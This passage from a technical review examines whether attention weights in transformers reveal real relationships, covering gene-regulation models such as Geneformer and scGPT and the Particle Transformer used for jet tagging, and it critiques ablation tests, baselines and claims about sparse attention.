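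Kendiukhov ran the same test with the rank correlation between two genes' expression levels, and with three single-gene statistics: variance, average expression and dropout rate (the share of cells with no reading for the gene). The table includes a second cell line, RPE1, from the lining of the retina, with attention weights taken from layer 15.

| Score used to rank the genes | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
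| Attention | 0.704 | 0.748 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Average expression | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Dropout rate | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| All three single-gene statistics | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention to them | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

In K562, attention learned from 30 million cells did no better than a correlation computed from one dataset. Variance did far better than either, although it contains no information about pairs of genes and so gives the same ranking whichever gene the biologists silenced. It probably works because some genes respond to almost any disturbance, and because changes are easier to detect in active genes.

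Adding attention to the single-gene statistics produced no improvement, although the 559,720 gene pairs were enough data to detect one of 0.005. The result was almost the same with more flexible models and with harder tests, in which the responding genes were also new to the model.

In RPE1, attention clearly beat correlation, but the single-gene statistics again did better, and attention again added nothing to them. Kendiukhov also subtracted from each score whatever the three statistics could predict, then compared the remainder with TRRUST, a database of known regulatory links. Attention's AUROC fell from 0.722 to 0.527, while correlation's rose from 0.656 to 0.692. Attention seems to have beaten correlation in RPE1 because it was a better proxy for the single-gene statistics.

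Attention's lead over correlation also depends on which genes are ranked. For 418 silenced genes that were themselves highly variable, attention scored 0.699 and correlation 0.723 when the ranking covered 3,309 genes. When it covered only the 2,000 most variable genes, attention scored 0.762 and correlation 0.593.

Attention may still add a little. Kendiukhov also compared each responding gene only with genes of similar variance, average expression and dropout rate. Attention still averaged 0.609 in K562, where those three statistics should no longer have helped much, but adding attention to them again brought no gain. The matching may have been loose, or the regression, which pooled all the experiments, may have missed rankings that hold only within a single experiment. In RPE1 the matched score was only 0.568, so anything attention adds is small.

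The paper's title names co-expression, the tendency of two genes to be active together, as the confound, but Kendiukhov acknowledges in the supplement that the main confound is the single-gene statistics. The supplement reports that controlling for co-expression left 97% of the association between attention and known regulatory links in K562, while controlling for the single-gene statistics removed about 76% of attention's ability to find those links.

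These tests also lack a good reference for which genes directly regulate which. Silencing a gene changes its direct targets, then the targets of those targets, so the experiments can't isolate direct regulation. TRRUST lists only a fraction of the real links. On one set of brain cells, attention scored 0.524 against TRRUST, and two programs for inferring gene networks scored 0.523 and 0.526, so that comparison can't distinguish a good method from a bad one. In K562 cells, however, attention was better than correlation at finding TRRUST links in six of the eight layers for which Kendiukhov lists scores. In the best layer, attention scored 0.750 and correlation scored 0.649.

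### Pooling different kinds of cell

One gene may regulate another in only one type of cell. Suppose the link has a score of ρ₁ in that type, which makes up n₁ of the N cells, and a score of zero everywhere else. The pooled score is then roughly

ρ ≈ (n₁ / N) ρ₁

A link with a score of 0.5 in a tenth of the cells would have a pooled score of 0.05, and a researcher would probably miss it. Kendiukhov proposes grouping the cells by type or state, scoring each pair within each group, and keeping either the highest score or the average.

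The evidence that pooling harms real attention maps is mixed. Kendiukhov built networks from scGPT's attention on kidney cells, keeping each gene's top 100 targets. Increasing the number of cells from 200 to 1,000 made these networks worse at recovering known links in all nine runs. But only 51 of about 3.7 million candidate pairs were known links. A random network of the same size would contain about three of them, so a few pairs could determine the result. The AUROC, which uses the whole ranking, improved in all nine runs.

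In the simulation mentioned earlier, attention matched the true network less well as the number of cells grew. That result can't settle the matter, because the attention matrices came from a formula that added noise to the true network, not from a trained model.

The case for grouping the cells has a similar weakness. Kendiukhov reports that grouping improved recovery by up to 1.85 times on brain tissue, but the supplement gives the same ratio for a simulated set of 600 cells, and the methods section describes computing correlations within each group rather than using attention. When grouping was applied to Geneformer's attention on 497 brain cells, the largest gain in any layer was 0.060 in AUROC, and the best layer, layer 13, did not improve. Grouping still makes sense for links that exist in only one cell type, but its benefit for real attention maps looks modest so far.

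### Disabling heads in Geneformer

Kendiukhov also disabled parts of Geneformer to test whether the "regulatory" heads, whose maps best match TRRUST, matter for predicting the effects of silencing a gene in K562 cells.

| Disabled part | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.704 |
| 5 heads that best match TRRUST | 0.704 |
| 20 heads that best match TRRUST | 0.703 |
| 50 heads that best match TRRUST | 0.701 |
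| 20 random heads | 0.697 |
| 50 random heads | 0.704 |
| Feed-forward network in layer 8 | 0.699 |
| All 18 heads in layer 14 | 0.704, no change at all |
| Feed-forward network in layer 15 | 0.704, no change at all |
| Feed-forward networks in layers 13 to 15 | 0.704, no change at all |

Kendiukhov concludes that the regulatory heads make no causal contribution and matter even less than random heads, and that the relevant computation is spread throughout the network.

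However, the AUROC in this test comes from one layer's attention weights, not from Geneformer's predictions about the effect of silencing a gene. Disabling a component can change only the weights that the network computes after it. Kendiukhov never states which layer supplied the weights after the ablations, but the results narrow it down. Disabling the feed-forward network in layer 8 changed the score, so the weights must come from a later layer. Disabling the feed-forward networks in layers 13 to 15 changed nothing, and since the feed-forward network follows attention within each layer, the weights must come from layer 13 or earlier. The baseline of 0.704 also exactly matches the score Kendiukhov reports for layer 13.

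The three results with no change at all therefore follow from the order of the layers in any network and carry no information about Geneformer. Kendiukhov checked that the interventions altered the model's internal states, and they evidently did, but only after the point of measurement.

The comparison with random heads has a related problem. Attention's match with TRRUST improves with depth and peaks at layer 15, so many of the best-matching heads probably come too late to affect the score, though some must come early enough, because disabling them changed it slightly. Roughly 70% of randomly chosen heads would come before layer 13, so random heads should affect the score more than the best-matching ones even if all heads are equally important. Random heads also had an erratic effect, since disabling 20 lowered the score but disabling 50 made no significant difference.

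One of Kendiukhov's own checks suggests the opposite. Giving every gene an equal weight in the ten best-matching heads changed Geneformer's output about 23 times as much as doing so in ten random heads. Depth could also explain this, because heads in later layers are closer to the output. *Interpreting Attention Mechanisms in Genomic Transformer Models* (2025), which covers scGPT and two models of DNA sequences, controls for depth by comparing heads in the same layers. In those comparisons, heads strongly linked to biological features mattered more for the task than uninformative heads.

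So the ablations are weak evidence that the regulatory heads are unimportant. The comparison with single-gene statistics is the stronger argument against reading gene networks from attention, and it doesn't depend on the ablations.

Kendiukhov tried once to include the value vectors, scoring each pair of genes by the similarity of the mixtures of content they receive. The best score was 0.587, compared with 0.706 for correlation. But two genes can receive similar mixtures without passing anything to each other, so multiplying each attention weight by the length of the corresponding value vector is still worth trying.

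### Attention as a source of hypotheses

Some biologists accept that attention weights are weak evidence about molecules and use them only to decide which pairs to study next. Wu, Maurya and colleagues (2026) do this for Alzheimer's disease in *ADInteractome*. For each of 18 types of neuron, they trained a transformer to distinguish cells from donors with severe Alzheimer's changes in the brain from cells from donors with none. They scored each pair of genes by its attention weight, averaged over all layers and heads and over the cells in which both genes were active. They divided the attention scores by three before the softmax, which made the weights more even.

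Each cell has its donor's label, and only nine of the 51 donors had no Alzheimer's changes. If some test cells come from donors who were also in the training set, a network could do well partly by recognising cells from those nine donors. The networks' high accuracy is therefore weaker support for the gene pairs than it seems.

Wu and colleagues checked their rankings against pairs of genes from BioGRID, a database of reported interactions, in which at least one gene has a known link to Alzheimer's. Their rankings placed these pairs higher than correlation-based rankings did. But because a pair needs only one linked gene to qualify, these pairs could rank high just because they contain certain genes, even if the ranking held no information about pairs.

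The same comparison gives some reason to suspect this, because a plain network without attention also beat the correlation methods, using a formula that gives a pair a high score whenever both genes have large vectors. Kendiukhov's results suggest a further baseline, ranking the pairs by the variance or average expression of their genes.

The gene DLG2 stood out in four of the five neuron types that Wu and colleagues examined closely. It helps to organise synapses, the junctions between neurons. Open Targets, a separate collection of molecular evidence, supported several of DLG2's pairs, including those with GRIN1 and GRIA3, but not others, such as the pair with SNAP25. The pattern held when the team used the top 800 pairs but weakened when they used the top 1,500.

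They also tested the pairs on the network itself. They set most of a cell's gene readings to zero, restored the readings for one pair and measured the change in accuracy. Restoring DLG2 pairs helped more than restoring random pairs in all four neuron types tested, and the difference was significant in two. The individual gains were small. In L5 ET neurons, every reported change is a multiple of 1/266, so the test probably used 266 cells. The largest gain there, 3.0 percentage points, would then mean eight more cells classified correctly.

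This is a useful check of importance, but it can't show that two genes interact. That would take two more measurements, one with each gene restored alone. In L5 ET neurons, restoring DLG2 with each of four partners produced exactly the same gain of 1.13 points. The simplest explanation is that DLG2 produced the gain by itself.

Using attention to generate hypotheses is reasonable as long as the resulting list is better than the lists from methods that need less computation. Wu and colleagues show that it is better than the list from correlation, but they have not yet shown the same for single-gene statistics.

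### Attention between particles

A jet typically contains a few dozen particles, and physicists want to know what produced it, such as a top quark or a Higgs boson. Particle Transformer, one of the best networks for this task, adds an extra term to each attention score:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + uᵢⱼ

A small network computes uᵢⱼ from four quantities that physicists already use to describe a pair of particles: the distance between their directions, their combined mass, the weaker particle's share of their momentum, and the weaker particle's momentum multiplied by the distance. Physicists call the table of uᵢⱼ values the interaction matrix, but "physics term" is a safer name because the table is only an input to the softmax and doesn't measure interaction in the four-term sense.

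In *Interpreting Transformers for Jet Tagging*, Wang, Gandrakota and colleagues (2024) studied a version trained on JetClass, a collection of 100 million simulated jets of ten kinds. Nearly all its attention weights were close to 0 or 1, so within each head a particle attended to at most one other. In jets from top quarks whose decay produced a lepton (here an electron or a muon), the trained network's last layer attended to the lepton much more than an untrained network did. Some heads connected only particles within the same subjet, a cluster inside the jet, while others connected only particles in different subjets.

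A map like this is much easier to read than thousands of small weights. Wang and colleagues then tested how much the small weights matter by limiting each head to the highest-scoring particles. The last two columns show how many background jets the network classified correctly for each one it mistook for a top quark, so higher is better.

| Particles allowed per head | Accuracy | Top quarks that decay to three quarks | Top quarks that decay to a lepton |
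|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.770 | 2,384 | 6,601 |
| 2 | 0.798 | 4,219 | 10,050 |
| 4 | 0.825 | 7,813 | 12,422 |
| 10 | 0.851 | 20,619 | 15,748 |
| 30 | 0.860 | 33,898 | 16,129 |
| All (up to 128) | 0.861 | 32,787 | 15,873 |

With one particle per head, false alarms became about 14 times as common for the three-quark decays but only 2.4 times as common for decays with a lepton. A single lepton is a strong clue, whereas a three-quark decay is recognisable only from the arrangement of many particles. A map that shows only the weights near 1 therefore leaves out more of the explanation for three-quark decays. Thirty particles, which is most of an average jet, were enough to restore full performance.

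### Where the sparse pattern comes from

Legge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Attention Sparse in Particle Transformer?*, asked whether the physics term causes this pattern. The weights were nearly binary in networks trained on JetClass or on a dataset of quark and gluon jets, but not in a network trained on Top Landscape. In the JetClass networks, the learned part of the score was often 10,000 to 100,000 times as large as the physics term. Legge and colleagues conclude that the learned part produces the sparse pattern.

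That ratio is a poor guide to how much the physics term matters, though. Adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so only the differences between scores affect them. If the learned part gives two particles scores of 50,000 and 50,001, the first gets 27% of the weight. Adding a physics term of 3 to only the first particle's score raises its share to 88%, although the learned part is over 16,000 times as large.

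Legge and colleagues also used a better measure, which was how often the physics term changed which particle had the highest score. This happened in only 3.6% of cases, but it happened at least once somewhere in the network for 85% of particles. Setting the physics term to zero in the trained network reduced its accuracy from 0.861 to 0.405, whereas a network trained without the term reached 0.849. The trained network therefore depends heavily on the term, even though the task hardly requires it. Vashishth and colleagues found a similar gap in language models between training with equal attention weights and imposing them after training.

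### Whether a sparse map is faithful

When a head gives particle j a weight close to 1, its output for particle i consists almost entirely of j's contribution. The claim of transfer is then safe for that head and layer, unless j's contribution is close to zero. The other claims are no easier to establish than with ordinary attention.

Sparse layers can still make every particle depend on many others. With eight heads, a particle can take in content from eight others in each layer and also keep its own. After two layers it could hold content from up to 81 particles, and after three the limit would be 729, far more than any jet contains. The particle maps that Wang and colleagues drew come from the last layer, where each row and column already represents a mixture of particles.

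A sparse map is also a poor guide to what happens when a particle is removed. Suppose i gives j a weight of 0.999 and the other particles share the remaining 0.001. Without j, the softmax scales their weights up to sum to 1, and the head's output depends mostly on the particle that had the second-largest weight. The map can't show which particle that is, because all the weights except j's look like zero. If it is a close neighbour of j with similar content, removing j may change the output very little.

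The exceptions to the sparse pattern may matter too. Legge and colleagues found that the largest weight was below 0.8 in only 0.88% of rows, but 42% of particles had at least one such row. Wang and colleagues lost accuracy when they limited each head to one particle. That loss could come from these few rows or from the tiny weights in all the others. Applying the limit to only one kind of row at a time could show which.

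### Interventions in a small Particle Transformer

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried more thoroughly to work out what the heads do. They trained a small Particle Transformer, with four layers of attention between particles and four heads in each, to distinguish top quarks from ordinary jets. Their jets came from the dataset on which Legge and colleagues had found no binary pattern, so we can't tell from this study whether sparse maps are faithful.

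They disabled each head in turn, picked the six with the largest effects and then switched off the other ten. The AUROC fell only from 0.979 to 0.953. But eight of 200 random sets of six heads did at least as well. At that rate, about 320 of the 8,008 possible sets would too, so this result is no reason to favor the chosen set's attention maps as the explanation.

Attention between particles also improves classification less than one might expect. Rai and Ganguly fitted a linear classifier to the average of the particles' vectors at each depth. Its AUROC was 0.918 before the first attention layer and 0.971 after it. The other three layers added only 0.006.

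Some of their other results are doubtful. They report that heads in the same layer are strongly redundant, because removing two together did much less harm than the sum of the separate effects. One can calculate each head's separate effect from their published sums. For all four same-layer pairs, removing both heads had the same effect, to within 0.001, as removing only the less important one. The most likely explanation is an error that left one of the two heads switched on. Pairs in different layers don't show this match, and their redundancy is much weaker.

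Rai and Ganguly also traced how information passes between heads. They ran the network on jets whose particles they had swapped with those of other jets, restored one head's original output and measured how much of the original classification score returned. But the swap had changed the average score only from 0.021 to 0.089, on a scale where top quarks and ordinary jets differ by about 6. Dividing by such a small difference inflates the recovery values. The head they call the primary source had a recovery value of 4.25, where 1 means full recovery, although restoring it moved the average score by only about 0.3. A second way of swapping gave effects in the same directions, but the difference used as the divisor was even smaller.

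They also compared attention weights with the measured quantities in the physics term. The same head attended mostly to pairs of particles that were close together and had a low combined mass, while several second-layer heads favoured pairs with a high mass. This helps describe the heads, but some correlation is inevitable because the network computes its attention scores partly from these quantities.

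Finally, Rai and Ganguly used the network's internal vectors to predict standard measurements of a jet's shape. A top quark often decays into three quarks, but measurements designed for two-part structure were easier to predict (R² of up to 0.945) than those for three-part structure (up to 0.804). They suggest that the network looks for the W boson, an intermediate product that decays into two quarks. This is plausible, but the two-part measurements were already much easier to predict before any attention was applied (0.670 against 0.374), so they may just be easier to compute from the input. Also, a measurement can be predictable from the vectors even if the network doesn't use it.

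### Better checks for both fields

Physicists simulate their jets, and a simulation can record, at least approximately, which original quark each particle descends from. They could therefore check whether particles that attend to each other share an origin, but none of these three studies did. Wang and colleagues compared attention with subjets instead, but an algorithm finds subjets from the same momenta that the network receives. Biologists studying protein contacts had measured structures to compare with, whereas those studying gene regulation have only partial databases and experiments that mix direct and indirect effects.

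Kendiukhov's comparison with single-gene statistics would be just as useful for jets. If every particle attends to the lepton, that pattern reflects a property of the lepton, not of pairs. To show that attention captures relations between particles, physicists would need to find that a pair's weight predicts something that the two particles' momenta and types do not.

Both groups could also measure interactions directly in their networks. Computing the four-term difference for every pair in a full jet of 40 particles takes 821 runs, which is feasible. A cell with 2,000 genes would need about two million runs, so biologists would have to test a sample, comparing highly ranked pairs with others whose genes have similar variance and average expression.
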